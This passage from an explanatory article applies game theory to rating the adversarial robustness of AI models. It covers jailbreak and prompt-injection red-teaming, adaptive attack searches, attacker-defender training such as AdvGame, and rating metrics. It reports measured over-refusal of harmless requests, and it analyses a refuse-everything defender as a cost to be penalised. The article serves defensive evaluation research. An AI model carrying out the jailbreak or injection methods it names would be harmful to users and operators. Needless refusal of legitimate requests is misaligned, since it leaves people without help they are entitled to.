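| Added positions (December 2023) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 4,096 | 65% |
| Added positions (May 2024) | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Ninth-round attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
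| Nine-round arms race | Fresh attacker | 512 | 81% |
| Nine-round arms race | Fresh attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic attacker | 65,536 | 78% |

The arms race helped the defender somewhat. The fresh attacker's win rate dropped to 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as much, and further training didn't raise it. But the ninth-round attacker, which had used 26 percent of the defender's computing power, won 42 percent of games even at 65,536 visits. Most of the successful attacks were variations on the same ring of stones, which people can easily learn to defend against, but the defenders had learned to recognise only particular rings and not the general danger.

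Tseng and colleagues found that defending against any fixed attack took little computing power. Finding new attacks was the bottleneck, and in the arms race, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing power as training the defenders. They suggest that PSRO might find and remove such weaknesses automatically, but they didn't test it. The newest KataGo network in their study dates from May 2024, so later versions may be harder or easier to beat. More recent work has found related problems in language models.

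In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues (2026) treat testing as a contest between an evaluator who looks for jailbreaks and a trainer who teaches the model to refuse them. They found that this training generalised only locally in Llama, Qwen and Mistral models, which refused a new prompt more often the closer it was to the training prompts. In their simplest mathematical model, prompts lie on a circle and the evaluator can move a known jailbreak around it. If each fix protects too short a stretch of the circle, the evaluator can keep finding failures for many rounds.

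Suppose each fix protects five degrees on either side of the jailbreak. The trainer then needs at least 36 fixes to cover the circle. After the first fix, the original prompt fails every time, but about 97 percent of its variants still work. An evaluator who retests only the original prompt would see the success rate drop from 100 percent to zero. Wang, Garcia-Bourrée and colleagues conclude that an audit can't distinguish a real fix from a memorised patch if it ignores how the trainer has adapted.

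### Training against several attackers at once

Robotics researchers have tried to prevent this kind of overfitting by training against several attackers. *Robust Reinforcement Learning using Adversarial Populations* (Vinitsky, Du and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a robot that learns to walk east while an attacker controls the wind. If the attacker always blows from the north, the robot learns to lean north and may topple when the wind changes. If several attackers blow from different directions, the robot has to learn to walk carefully.

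Their experiments used three simulated robots, a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called Half-Cheetah and a four-legged "ant". The attackers could disturb a robot's movements with up to a quarter of the robot's maximum force. At the start of each practice run, the training program picked one attacker at random, each equally likely. The attackers differed only because of random starting values and chance events in training.

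Vinitsky and colleagues first exchanged attackers between training runs. A robot that had trained against one attacker did well against that attacker but very badly against attackers from other runs, even though all the runs used the same method. Robots that had trained against three attackers coped with the newcomers. The researchers then tested the robots on eight new combinations of slippery and rough body parts, which they had kept out of both training and tuning. The table gives the average rewards, where higher is better:

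| Training | Hopper | Half-Cheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 472 | 5,592 | 2,908 |
| One attacker | 913 | 5,664 | 3,206 |
| Three attackers | 1,598 | 6,046 | 3,272 |
| Five attackers | 1,565 | 6,406 | 3,203 |
| Random friction and weight | 1,636 | 3,656 | 3,613 |

Training against three attackers worked better than training against one for every robot, though only slightly for the ant. In tests with up to 11 attackers, the hopper's robustness peaked at about three, perhaps because each attacker got less practice when more of them shared the same training time. Vinitsky and colleagues don't know why populations help. The group may approximate an equilibrium mixture, or a larger group may be more likely to include one strong attacker.

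The last row shows how training for the average can fail. These robots practised under random friction and weight, within ranges the researchers chose. This worked best for the hopper and the ant, but left Half-Cheetah worse off than no special training. It had learned to do very well on slippery surfaces but did worse on others. The problem disappeared when the researchers chose a different range of friction, so the result depended on their prior.

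*Program-Level Adversarial Co-Adaptive Self-Play for Robotic Security* (2026) describes a more recent experiment with coding agents as the attackers and defenders. Five attackers and one shared defender rewrote their programs over eight generations, for a simulated car and a simulated humanoid robot. In the fifth and sixth generations, the attackers shifted towards attacking the new defence itself. A table drawn up before the defence existed couldn't include such an attack. The experiment had only one run for each robot, so it can't show how often this would happen.

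### Keeping some attackers out of training

Developers routinely test machine-learning systems on data not used in training, and robustness tests need the same separation for attackers. A developer can use one group of attackers to train the model, a second to choose between versions and a third only for the final score. The separation achieves little if the third group contains near-copies of the first, so the developer should divide attacks by method or research team rather than at random.

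Held-out attackers can still be out of date because they were designed for other models. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) addresses this by testing in two stages. The first uses a fixed set of adversarial prompts that other researchers generated by attacking various open models. The second runs the attack methods PAIR, TAP and GCG directly against the finished model. The paper's new training method did better than competing methods in the second stage too, especially against PAIR and TAP.

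*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) also reports held-out and adaptive attacks separately. Six adaptive attacks succeeded an average of 2.9 percent of the time against its defended version of Qwen3-4B, compared with 12.5 percent against an earlier defence. The strongest of the six succeeded 7.5 percent of the time. A seventh attack might succeed more often, so a test should include attackers that nobody has trained before.

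*AutoDojo* (2026), a prompt injection benchmark, goes furthest in this direction by searching for new attacks on whichever defence it is testing. If a developer trains a detector on those attacks, the benchmark searches again for wording that the new detector misses. Its scores are harder to compare over time than those from a fixed list, because each defence faces different attacks. To keep the comparison fair, a tester should give every search the same method, computing budget and access to the model.

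Repeating the search also lets a tester estimate part of the coverage error. If 20 independent searches against the finished model all fail to reach a 10 percent success rate, the tester can be 95 percent confident that another search of the same kind would have less than a 14 percent chance of reaching it. Lowering that limit to 1 percent would take about 300 failed searches. A single failed search supports almost no conclusion, however many prompts it included.

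This estimate covers only searches of the same kind, so the tester should also vary the methods and starting points. In the Go experiments, attackers that continued from a fully trained cyclic attacker kept finding new rings. An attacker that started from an earlier version found a different type of trick, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones. A weak search could make any defence look strong, so the tester should also run each attack against an undefended system, as the robotics study did, and leave out attacks that fail even there.

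Once a developer has trained a model against a fresh attacker, a low success rate may just mean that the model has learned that attack. Testing the next version therefore requires new searches for attacks. Some defences depend less on which attacks their developers have seen. The most robust in *AutoDojo*'s tests, CaMeL and ROPE, restrict where an AI agent may get the information it uses in an action, such as the address it sends an email to. They don't try to recognise malicious text.

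## What changes when attackers have different aims and costs?

The games so far leave out the time, skill and computing power needed to find a new attack. In these games, attackers also want exactly what the defender wants to prevent. If either simplification is dropped, the payoffs may no longer add up to zero. The game may then no longer have a single value that a linear program can find.

### When attacks cost something

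Suppose each use of A1 costs the attacker 0.1, in the same units as the success rate. A 50 percent chance of success with A1 is then worth as much as a 40 percent chance with a free method. If c(a) is the cost of attack a, the attackers' payoff is L(m, a) − c(a), while the defender's is still −L(m, a). The two payoffs add up to −c(a) instead of zero.

This game has the same equilibria as a zero-sum game. Adding c(a) to the defender's payoff makes the two payoffs sum to zero, and it doesn't affect the defender's choice because, against any given attack, it adds the same amount for every model. *A Manifold of Polynomial Time Solvable Bimatrix Games* (2019) calls two games strategically equivalent if they have the same players, strategies and Nash equilibria. *Rank Reduction in Bimatrix Games* (2019) describes the general case, in which the sum of the payoffs depends on only one player's choice.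 An evaluator can therefore subtract each attack's cost from its column and solve the linear program as before.

In MAGIC, the training method by Wen and colleagues, the attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a bonus or penalty for the format of the attacker's output.

Charging for A1 in the running example has a surprising effect:

| Cost of A1 | Attackers' shares of A1, A2, A3 | Defender's shares of M1, M2, M3 | Average attack success rate |
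|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.40 |
| 0.1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.42, 0.30, 0.28 | 0.40 |
| 0.6 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.86, 0.12, 0.02 | 0.40 |
| 0.7 | 0, 0.11, 0.89 | 0.89, 0.11, 0 | 0.19 |

Attackers use A1 just as often when it costs 0.1, or even 0.6, as when it is free. At equilibrium, each side's mixture must give the other no reason to switch. A1's cost doesn't affect the defender's payoffs, so using each method a third of the time is still the only attacker mixture that makes M1, M2 and M3 equally good. The defender's mixture has to change, however, because the cost lowers the attackers' payoff from A1. At a cost of 0.1, the defender uses M1 more often, which raises A1's success rate to 0.467 and lowers the other two to 0.367. Subtracting A1's cost gives attackers the same payoff, 0.367, from every method. They stop using A1 only when its cost passes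 about 0.63.

The attackers' equilibrium shares are therefore a poor forecast of how attackers will react to a penalty on A1. If the defender kept using equal thirds, A1 would be worth 0.3 and the other methods 0.4, so attackers who noticed would drop A1 at once. The equilibrium prediction depends on the defender relying more on M1 as the penalty grows, which a developer who has released one fixed model can't do. To predict the effect of account bans or slower responses, an evaluator should work out how attackers would respond to the model actually in use.

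The equivalence also fails if the attacker's cost depends on the model, because the sum of the payoffs then depends on both sides' choices. The cost can vary because an attacker who stops at the first success makes fewer attempts against a weak model than against a strong one, and because some developers ban accounts faster than others.

Unequal harms cause the same problem if only the defender cares about them. Suppose again that a success by A3 does ten times the usual damage. Attackers who want to do damage use only A3, as in the earlier calculation. But if they care only about succeeding, then with the same success rates, the equilibrium shares are 47.6 percent each for A1 and A2 and 4.8 percent for A3. A3's share is small because even occasional use does enough damage to make the defender guard against it.

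### The price of refusal

A defender who cares only about safety can deploy M0, the model that refuses everything. To prevent this, the evaluator has to penalize refusals of legitimate requests. If the defender's loss is the attack success rate plus a refusal penalty, the defender still uses only M0 when M0's penalty is below 0.4. Above 0.4, the defender never uses M0 and the original equilibrium returns. Setting the penalty requires a judgement about how much lost help is as bad as one successful attack, which can't be derived from the payoff table.

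The game is still strategically equivalent to a zero-sum one as long as the refusal cost depends only on the model. This case mirrors the attack-cost example. If M1 refuses some harmless requests, at a cost of 0.1, the defender's shares stay equal, while the attackers' shares move to 25 percent for A1, 39 percent for A2 and 37 percent for A3. M1's attack success rate against this mixture is 0.333, compared with 0.433 for M2 and M3. M1 looks safer although it has not become harder to attack, so evaluators should publish the refusal costs alongside these scores.

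Developers face the same choice when they train a defender. In *Learning to Attack and Defend*, Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026) reward a defender for resisting attacks and for giving useful answers to harmless requests, to avoid what they call a "degenerate refuse-everything strategy". The harmless requests go straight to the defender, so the attacker cannot affect the reward for helpfulness. MAGIC's attacker, however, rewrites harmless requests as well as harmful ones, and is rewarded if the defender refuses a harmless one.

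### AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, a paper by researchers at Meta, argues against making the attacker's reward the exact opposite of the defender's, because the attacker can then win by making the defender produce gibberish. Suppose the defender scores 1 for safely deflecting a harmful request and 0 for anything else. A zero-sum attacker then gains as much from gibberish as from bomb-making instructions, and gibberish is probably easier to provoke. An attacker that learns to provoke gibberish gives the defender little practice against real jailbreaks.

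The AdvGame method rewards the attacker for making the defender confuse harmful and harmless requests. When the original request is harmful, it rewards the attacker if the defender complies, and the defender if it deflects by offering safe, related information. When the request is harmless, these rewards are reversed. Gibberish helps neither side. A judge model checks that the attacker has kept the meaning of the original request, so the attacker can't win by replacing it with a different one.

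The attacker and defender are separate models that train at the same time. The judge picks the better of two responses, because language models are more reliable at comparing responses than at scoring them numerically. The table compares AdvGame with the zero-sum method Self-RedTeam. HarmBench and DAN (short for "Do Anything Now") are collections of jailbreak prompts.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame | Llama 3.1 8B: original | Self-RedTeam | AdvGame |
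|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench attacks | 31.6% | 16.8% | 4.7% | 25.0% | 14.9% | 7.4% |
| WildJailbreak attacks | 69.6% | 41.1% | 8.5% | 58.6% | 11.5% | 6.4% |
| DAN attacks | 36.3% | 36.3% | 10.3% | 49.3% | 32.3% | 42.0% |
| GCG attacks | 61.6% | 23.4% | 25.3% | 42.8% | 25.3% | 24.4% |
| Harmless WildJailbreak requests answered | 100% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 98.8% | 72.8% | 69.9% |

AdvGame made Qwen much safer and only slightly less helpful. The Llama version lost far more helpfulness, refusing about 30 percent of harmless requests even though training rewarded helpfulness. It also resisted DAN attacks less well than Self-RedTeam.

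These results don't establish how much of the improvement came from giving up the zero-sum reward, because no experiment changed only that. Other design choices also mattered. When the researchers had the judge score responses one at a time, the HarmBench rate for Qwen rose from 4.7 to 14.1 percent. The rate rose to 19.9 percent when they generated training examples with the latest version of each model instead of a running average of recent versions. Keeping the attacker fixed raised the HarmBench rate only to 5.1 percent, but it roughly doubled the WildJailbreak rate, to 16.6 percent.

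The Meta researchers also found training unstable with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that compares several responses to the same prompt. Bullwinkel and colleagues got GRPO to work when they trained the attacker alone first and kept the different rewards on comparable scales. But their attackers became less varied over time, which may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks. Two published remedies didn't fix this loss of variety.

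### When there are several equilibria

A game that isn't equivalent to a zero-sum one can have several equilibria with different attack success rates. Suppose a defender chooses between an open model and a guarded one, while attackers, who care only about succeeding, choose between a prank and a theft. A successful theft does 1 unit of damage and a successful prank does 0.1. The guarded model's extra refusals add 0.1 to the defender's loss.

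| Model | Prank | Theft |
|---|---|---|
| Open | 90% success, defender loses 0.09 | 50% success, defender loses 0.50 |
| Guarded | 10% success, defender loses 0.11 | 30% success, defender loses 0.40 |

Attackers prefer pranks when the defender uses the open model, and the defender prefers the open model when attackers choose pranks, so this pair is an equilibrium. The guarded model and theft form a second equilibrium for the same reason. In a third, both sides randomize over all their options, and 37 percent of attacks succeed. The defender is much better off when 90 percent of pranks succeed than when 30 percent of thefts do, so the attack success rate alone no longer shows how well the defender is doing.

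AdvGame avoids this ambiguity in theory by penalising each model for moving away from its starting point, which gives the idealised game only one equilibrium. A rating method for existing models needs some other way to choose between equilibria.

One approach is to look for a correlated equilibrium, which Robert Aumann introduced in 1974. A mediator draws a pair of choices at random and privately tells each side its part. The arrangement is a correlated equilibrium if neither side ever gains by disobeying. In the example, the mediator could toss a coin to choose between open-and-prank and guarded-and-theft, which gives an average success rate of 60 percent. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each side decides whether to obey before it hears its instruction, so more arrangements qualify. Linear programming can find both kinds, even with more than two players.

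*Game Theoretic Rating in N-player general-sum games with Equilibria* (2022) rates each strategy by its expected payoff under such an equilibrium. A game usually has many of these equilibria, and the maximum-entropy rule for choosing one is again sensitive to copied strategies. The deviation ratings of Marris and colleagues use the coarse correlated equilibrium that players would lose most by leaving, as in the zero-sum case. A copied strategy repeats a condition that this equilibrium already meets, so the ratings don't change. In the example, the chosen equilibrium gives open-and-prank a probability of five-sixths and guarded-and-theft one-sixth. The success rate is 80 percent, and the two models tie.

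Liu and colleagues propose a method for selecting a Nash equilibrium. Both sides start by choosing almost at random, following the quantal response model. The method then makes them gradually more rational and tracks how their choices change. The starting shares use the entropy that accounts for similarity, so copies count as one option. In the example, the choices end at open-and-prank, with a 90 percent success rate.

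Developers and attackers don't have a mediator, and nothing forces them to become rational gradually from a random start. Omidshafiei, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2019), in *α-Rank*, instead model how strategies spread by imitation. Each side is a population whose members all use the same strategy. Occasionally one member tries something new, and the others may copy it until it takes over or dies out. If the new strategy raises the payoff by Δ, the chance that it takes over a population of size m is

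ρ = (1 − e^(−αΔ)) / (1 − e^(−αmΔ))

The parameter α measures how strongly imitation favours better strategies. When α is large, improvements usually spread and harmful changes almost never do. A strategy's score is the long-run share of time its population spends using it. This score is unique for any fixed α.

With a large α, the populations in the example spend nearly all their time at guarded-and-theft, where 30 percent of attacks succeed. The defender loses only 0.02 by switching to the guarded model while attackers play pranks, so the populations leave open-and-prank fairly easily. At guarded-and-theft, whichever side switches loses at least 0.1. α-Rank therefore selects the opposite outcome from Liu and colleagues' method, and neither result is a mistake. An evaluator who reports one of these ratings has to explain why the rating's model of behaviour fits the attackers in question.

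α-Rank also differs from Nash equilibrium in the running example. The defender's population spends about 30 percent of its time on each of M1, M2 and M3 and 11 percent on M4, which Nash players never use. M4 survives because a population accepts any improvement, and replacing M1 with M4 is an improvement when attackers use A1. The average attack success rate is 36 percent, slightly below the game's value of 40 percent.

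Copies of a strategy do affect α-Rank scores. In rock-paper-scissors, each move scores a third. If someone adds a second copy of rock, scissors falls to a fifth because two strategies can now displace it. Paper rises to two-fifths, and the two rocks share the remaining two-fifths. A red team that submitted the same jailbreak twice could change the ratings this way.

### What these ratings found on real models

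Omidshafiei and colleagues tested α-Rank on game-playing programs, not language models. Among seven versions of AlphaGo, the full version received the entire score. Among 56 snapshots of AlphaZero taken while it learned chess, the final one ranked first with a score of 0.39, but one from 86 percent of the way through training ranked fifth, above several later ones. In a simulated football game with ten programs, six survived in the long run, and many of the programs beat each other in cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

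Liu and colleagues rated 17 language models on 500 prompts, using a three-player game like the one Marris and colleagues used for LiveBench. One player looks for prompts that separate the models chosen by the other two. Liu and colleagues' game also penalizes one of those two for picking the same model as the other.

On the original prompts, the equilibrium and Elo rankings were similar, and both put Gemini 1.5 Pro first. The researchers then added copies of prompts on which Gemini did badly. Its Elo rank fell sharply with 250 extra prompts, but it stayed first in the equilibrium rankings even with 500. This protection against copies disappeared when the researchers used ordinary entropy to choose the equilibrium. With near-copies, the protection is not guaranteed, although the rankings changed only gradually.

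Gemini 1.5 Pro's first place is less certain than its resistance to copies. Gemini was also the judge, and Liu and colleagues warn that it may have favoured its own answers. The result also depended on the type of equilibrium, since Gemini was the sole winner at the Nash equilibrium but tied with two GPT-4 models at the coarse correlated equilibrium. The four-way tie on LiveBench also came from a coarse correlated equilibrium.

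These studies measure answer quality, and their prompt player looks for differences between models rather than trying to attack them. A red team that adopted the same game would concentrate on attacks that break one model and not another. An attack that breaks every model equally often would earn the prompt player nothing, even though it might be the most dangerous. To measure safety, an evaluator should therefore replace the prompt player's payoff with one that reflects the attackers' actual aim.

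### A separate game for each kind of request

All these methods produce one overall rating, although models have different strengths. In September 2026, Ma and colleagues proposed NashEval, which solves a separate game for each context, such as a prompt, a task or a group of users. Two players each choose a mixture of models, and each wants people to prefer its choice. The models used at equilibrium are the winners for that context. Solving a new game for every prompt would take too long, so the method trains a program to predict the equilibrium directly. It also corrects for gaps in the data, since people usually compare only a few of the models on any prompt.

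Ma and colleagues tested NashEval on ten language models and 8,742 prompts, with preferences from three judges. Its average exploitability was 0.380, modestly better than the 0.395 to 0.470 of the other methods, but one simpler method slightly beat it in a direct comparison. In a simulation with a single judge whose preferences were not circular, NashEval did about as well as the best simpler method.

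The same idea could help a defender who can send requests to different models. In the earlier example of three Claude models, a defender who recognised the category of every request could send child safety requests to Fable 5.1 and ethical and social ones to Opus 4.8. This would lower the success rate in the attackers' best category from 10.2 to 8.0 percent.

NashEval takes the context as given, but an attacker writes the prompt and can disguise it. If a request for malware looks like a question about ethics, the defender may send it to a model that is weak against malware requests. A safety evaluation of this kind would have to treat the disguise as part of the attack and test the models together with the software that assigns requests to them.

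## Can one measure combine the average and the worst case?

In the running example, M4 does worst of the four models on the plain average and best against its worst attacker. An evaluator who cares about both can give each a weight. Suppose attackers are expected to follow the mix μ, but with probability e the attacker is instead whichever one does best against the deployed model. The score of model m is then

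(1 − e) Σₐ μ(a) L(m, a) + e maxₐ L(m, a)

With equal shares for the three attackers, M1, M2 and M3 each score 0.4 + 0.5e. M4 scores 0.5 for every e, so it beats them once e exceeds 0.2. The same formula applied to the flexible attackers in the 70-20-10 mix, where M4 overtook M3 once their share reached 43 percent. That share described real people, while e can also express the evaluator's doubts about μ. Statisticians call the resulting mixture a contaminated prior.

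It is a special case of a rule called gamma-minimax. The evaluator lists a set Γ of plausible priors and judges each model by its highest average over that set:

max over μ in Γ of Σₐ μ(a) L(m, a)

This measure equals the average score if Γ contains a single prior, and the worst-attacker score if Γ contains every prior, because the worst prior puts all its weight on one attacker. For a contaminated prior, Γ contains every mix in which each attacker keeps at least a fraction 1 − e of its expected share. At e = 0.2 in the running example, each attacker makes at least 27 percent of the attempts, so none can make more than 47 percent. An evaluator who thinks one attacker could exceed 47 percent while the other two split the rest should therefore prefer M4.

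Γ can also come from a disagreement between experts. Suppose one expects the 70-20-10 mix and another expects the reverse, with 10 percent of attempts from A1 and 70 percent from A3:

| Model | Average under 70-20-10 | Average under 10-20-70 | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| M2 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.33 |
| M3 | 0.20 | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| M4 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first expert would choose M3 and the second M1, but the gamma-minimax choice is M2. Both experts expect few attempts from A2, the only attacker that M2 resists badly. Averages are linear in the shares, so M2's score can't exceed 0.33 under any blend of the two forecasts. If both experts are wrong about A2, the score could be as high as 0.9.

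### Regret

Minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, compares each model with the best choice for the attacker that actually turns up. A model's largest regret is

maxₐ [ L(m, a) − min over m′ of L(m′, a) ]

For every attacker in the running example, some model limits it to 0.1. M4's largest regret is therefore 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, while M1, M2 and M3 each have a largest regret of 0.8. Li and Wellman's regret measures this gap against one equilibrium mixture, whereas the largest regret is the maximum gap over all possible mixtures.

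Regret can still distinguish between models when all of them can be broken and their worst-attacker scores saturate. Suppose someone finds an attack that succeeds 95 percent of the time against all four models. Every worst-attacker score becomes 0.95, so the models tie under the minimax rule. The regrets stay at 0.4 and 0.8, because no choice of model would have helped against the new attack.

For the same reason, low regret doesn't mean a model is safe. Regret, like the equilibrium score, also depends on rival models. If M3's developer withdraws it, M1's largest regret drops to 0.7 and M2's stays at 0.8, which breaks their tie. If the evaluator adds M0, which refuses everything, the best result against every attacker is 0, and each model's largest regret equals its worst-attacker score.

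### The worst share of attacks

Other compromises look at the whole distribution of attacks and give more weight to the successful ones. Rice, Bair and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness between the worst and average case*, use a scale called the q-norm. Applied to attack success rates, it is

( Σₐ μ(a) L(m, a)^q )^(1/q)

At q = 1 this measure equals the average, and as q grows it approaches the worst-attacker score. M1 scores 0.40 at q = 1, 0.54 at q = 2 and 0.81 at q = 10. M4 overtakes M1 at about q = 1.7.

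Rice and colleagues measured three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 in this way. An "attack" here is one small change to a picture, and every change within a fixed limit is equally likely. The numbers are the classifiers' losses, where lower is better:

| Training | q = 1 | q = 10 | q = 100 | q = 1,000 | Worst change found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.453 | 0.841 | 2.718 | 4.991 | 18.142 |
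| On random changes | 0.405 | 0.546 | 1.490 | 3.140 | 14.240 |
| Against attacks | 0.733 | 0.734 | 0.743 | 0.796 | 1.411 |

The classifier trained on random changes was best at q = 1 and q = 10, and the one trained against attacks was best from q = 100 upwards. The score is hard to estimate at high values of q because it depends on a few rare changes. For the ordinary classifier at q = 1,000, simple random sampling gave an estimate of 1.216, while a method that concentrates its samples on damaging changes gave 4.991.

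Robey, Chamon and colleagues (2022) object in *Probabilistically Robust Learning* that it is hard to say what a q of 10 or 100 means in practice. They prefer a quantile, the lowest level that at most a share ρ of attacks exceeds. An evaluator who sets ρ to 1 percent ignores the worst 1 percent of attacks. In the running example with equal shares, M1's quantile score is 0.2 at ρ = 1/3, because the evaluator ignores A1, and 0.9 at any smaller ρ. At ρ = 1/3, the score would still be 0.2 if A1 succeeded every time.

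Robey and colleagues argue that training against the worst case overcompensates for rare events. Their classifier resisted at least 99 percent of random changes on 88.6 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures, compared with 82.9 percent of pictures for the best of nine other methods. It also labelled 93.8 percent of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 84.8 percent for that method. But when an attacker searched for a damaging change, their classifier labelled only 0.7 percent of pictures correctly, compared with 50.0 percent for the other method. Ignoring rare failures makes sense when the changes are random noise, but not when an attacker is searching for those failures.

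The average over the worst fraction ρ of attacks, which financial analysts call conditional value at risk, takes account of how bad the tail is. At ρ = 2/3, M1 scores (0.9 + 0.2) / 2 = 0.55, and M4 is the better choice for any ρ below 0.75. Choosing a model by this measure is again a gamma-minimax rule, but it caps each attacker's share at 1/ρ times the expected share, whereas a contaminated prior sets a minimum share. Robey and colleagues used this measure to train their classifier because the quantile is difficult to optimise.

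For language models, the number of independent attempts, N, can play the same role as q. If θ is the chance that a harmful request works on one attempt, the average of 1 − (1 − θ)^N over all requests equals the ordinary attack success rate at N = 1 and rises with N towards the share of requests that can ever work. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) treats θ as unknown and models it with a Beta distribution, a flexible family of distributions between 0 and 1. The success rate over several attempts depends on the spread of θ as well as its mean. With a mean of 10 percent, ten attempts give a success rate of 53 percent under a Beta(1, 9) distribution, but 26 percent under a Beta(0.1, 0.9) distribution, in which most requests almost never work and a few nearly always do.

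### Two scores for game-playing programs

Researchers in multi-agent reinforcement learning, who train programs to act among other learning programs, have tried measuring the average and the worst case separately before combining them. In *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors*, Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues (2023) used 43 programs from two competitions in the early 2000s, with matches of 1,000 rounds. A program that moves at random can't be exploited, but it can't exploit weak opponents either. A program that tries to predict its opponents wins more, but its own moves may become predictable.

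Lanctot and colleagues calculated each program's average result against the whole population and the most that any member of the population won from it. Their aggregate score is the first number minus the second:

| Program | Average result | Largest loss | Aggregate score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenberg | 288.2 (1st) | 3.6 | 284.5 (1st) |
| Iocainebot | 255.0 (2nd) | 5.0 | 250.0 (2nd) |
| Halbot | 212.4 (4th) | 176.2 | 36.2 (15th) |
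| Russrocker4 | 172.3 (8th) | 529.8 | −357.4 (29th) |
| Randbot | 0.2 (27th) | 1.2 | −1.0 (17th) |

Giving the average and the worst case equal weight produces the same ranking as a contaminated prior with e = 0.5. Lanctot and colleagues note that other weights may suit other purposes. Randbot, which moves at random, overtakes Russrocker4 once e passes about 0.25. Greenberg stays first for any e up to 0.99, so we can tell which program is best without choosing exact weights.

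The largest loss is measured only against opponents in the population. When Lanctot and colleagues trained new opponents against each program, the average largest loss rose from 316 to 420. In their tests, a learner won about 220 points per match after practising against all 43 programs, but only 120 to 130 when it practised against 33 and faced the other ten. DeepMind's Melting Pot, a set of multi-agent tests from 2021, places trained agents among co-players they have never met as standard.

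The best learner overall practised partly against the 43 programs and partly against a copy of itself that was learning at the same time. It averaged 258 points and its largest loss was 11, which placed it between the second and third programs on the aggregate score. A method designed to reach an equilibrium was hard to exploit but won almost nothing.

Li and Wellman compared a plain average with regret at equilibrium, and measured how much luck in training affected each. Their meta-game framework treats each training method as one strategy in a larger game. They tested 17 methods in a negotiation game in which two players divide goods worth ten points to each, with ten random starts per method. They then drew ten starts per method at random, allowing repeats, built a payoff table from them and solved it for the equilibrium with the highest entropy. Repeating this a million times, a technique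 called bootstrapping, gave a 95 percent interval for every score. The table shows five of the methods:

| Method | Regret at equilibrium | Average against all methods |
|---|---|---|
| G-Search-R-NaD | 0.002 ± 0.020 (1st) | 6.158 ± 0.040 (2nd) |
| G-Search | 0.010 ± 0.046 (2nd) | 6.215 ± 0.015 (1st) |
| R-NaD | 0.045 ± 0.043 (3rd) | 5.977 ± 0.027 (6th) |
| G-Search-IDPPO | 0.480 ± 0.062 (8th) | 6.088 ± 0.031 (3rd) |
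| FCP | 1.116 ± 0.096 (14th) | 5.804 ± 0.013 (10th) |

R-NaD is self-play designed to approach an equilibrium, and IDPPO is more ordinary self-play. "G-Search" means the program also looks ahead before each move. FCP trains against a collection of earlier self-play programs. G-Search-IDPPO beat R-NaD on average but did much worse at equilibrium, and the intervals are too far apart for luck in training to explain the reversal. The two leading methods also changed order, but their regrets are too close to tell which is better.

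Three of the 17 methods were simple rules, including one that accepts every offer, and the plain average also rewards success against them. However, the disagreement depended on the game. In a second version, which rewarded quick deals, the top four methods were the same on both measures.

A red team could use the same procedure for attackers trained by reinforcement learning, whose strength can vary between training runs. The intervals would show whether a difference between two models remains after accounting for that variation.

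### Keeping several specialists

All these compromises assume that the defender deploys one model and keeps it. In *Beyond Worst-case Attacks*, Liu, Deng and colleagues (2024) instead keep a small set of control policies for a simulated robot, whose sensor readings the attackers distort, and learn during use which policy works best. They argue that training a single policy against the strongest attacker sacrifices performance when attacks are weak or absent.

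The PROTECTED method keeps only non-dominated policies. A policy is dominated if some mixture of the others does at least as well against every attacker. In the running example, M4 is dominated because an even mixture of M1, M2 and M3 limits every attacker to 0.4, compared with 0.5 under M4. The defender should therefore discard M4, even though both the worst-attacker rule and minimax regret select it.

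The defender starts by using the remaining policies equally often, then shifts towards those that earn more. If all attackers used A1, a defender in the running example would end up using M3 most of the time. For K models and T attempts, the method limits how far the defender can fall behind the best single model in hindsight. The expected attack success rate is higher than it would have been against that model by at most

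2 √( K ln K / T )

With three models, the defender needs about 1,300 attempts to lower this limit to 0.1. The defender must also find out whether each attack succeeded, and attackers must not see which model it has drawn. The approach is therefore unsuitable for harms where one successful attack would be catastrophic.

Liu, Deng and colleagues compared a set of five policies with WocaR-PPO, which trains a single policy for the worst case. The table gives average rewards, where higher is better:

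| Robot | No attack: WocaR-PPO | No attack: PROTECTED | Strongest attack: WocaR-PPO | Strongest attack: PROTECTED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,616 | 3,652 | 2,579 | 2,896 |
| Walker | 4,156 | 6,319 | 2,722 | 5,803 |
| Half-Cheetah | 6,032 | 7,095 | 4,269 | 4,411 |
| Ant | 5,596 | 5,769 | 3,164 | 4,312 |

PROTECTED did better in all eight comparisons, by a wide margin for the walker. Against the strongest attack, its lead for the hopper and Half-Cheetah was smaller than the variation between its own runs. But WocaR-PPO beat PROTECTED on Half-Cheetah against another trained attacker, by 5,365 to 5,089. The robots found their best policy within 800 practice runs, but the initial training took about twice as long as for earlier methods. Liu, Deng and colleagues prove that in some problems the set of policies must grow exponentially with the number of steps in the task, though about three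 policies were enough in these experiments.

### What a single number hides

Someone has to choose e, Γ, q, ρ or N, and the choice can decide the ranking. M1's developer could set e to 0.1 and report that M1 beats M4, 0.45 to 0.50. Using the same tests, M4's developer could set e to 0.3 and report that M4 wins, 0.50 to 0.55. Minimax regret has no such setting, but the choice of rival models has a similar effect. An evaluator can fix the setting before testing, or report where the ranking changes, as in "M4 is better for every e above 0.2".

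A compromise measure can also have the faults of the measures it combines. At e = 0.2, all four models score 0.50. If a tester adds two copies of A2, M1's score improves to 0.40 and M2's worsens to 0.66, because the copies distort the average part of the score.

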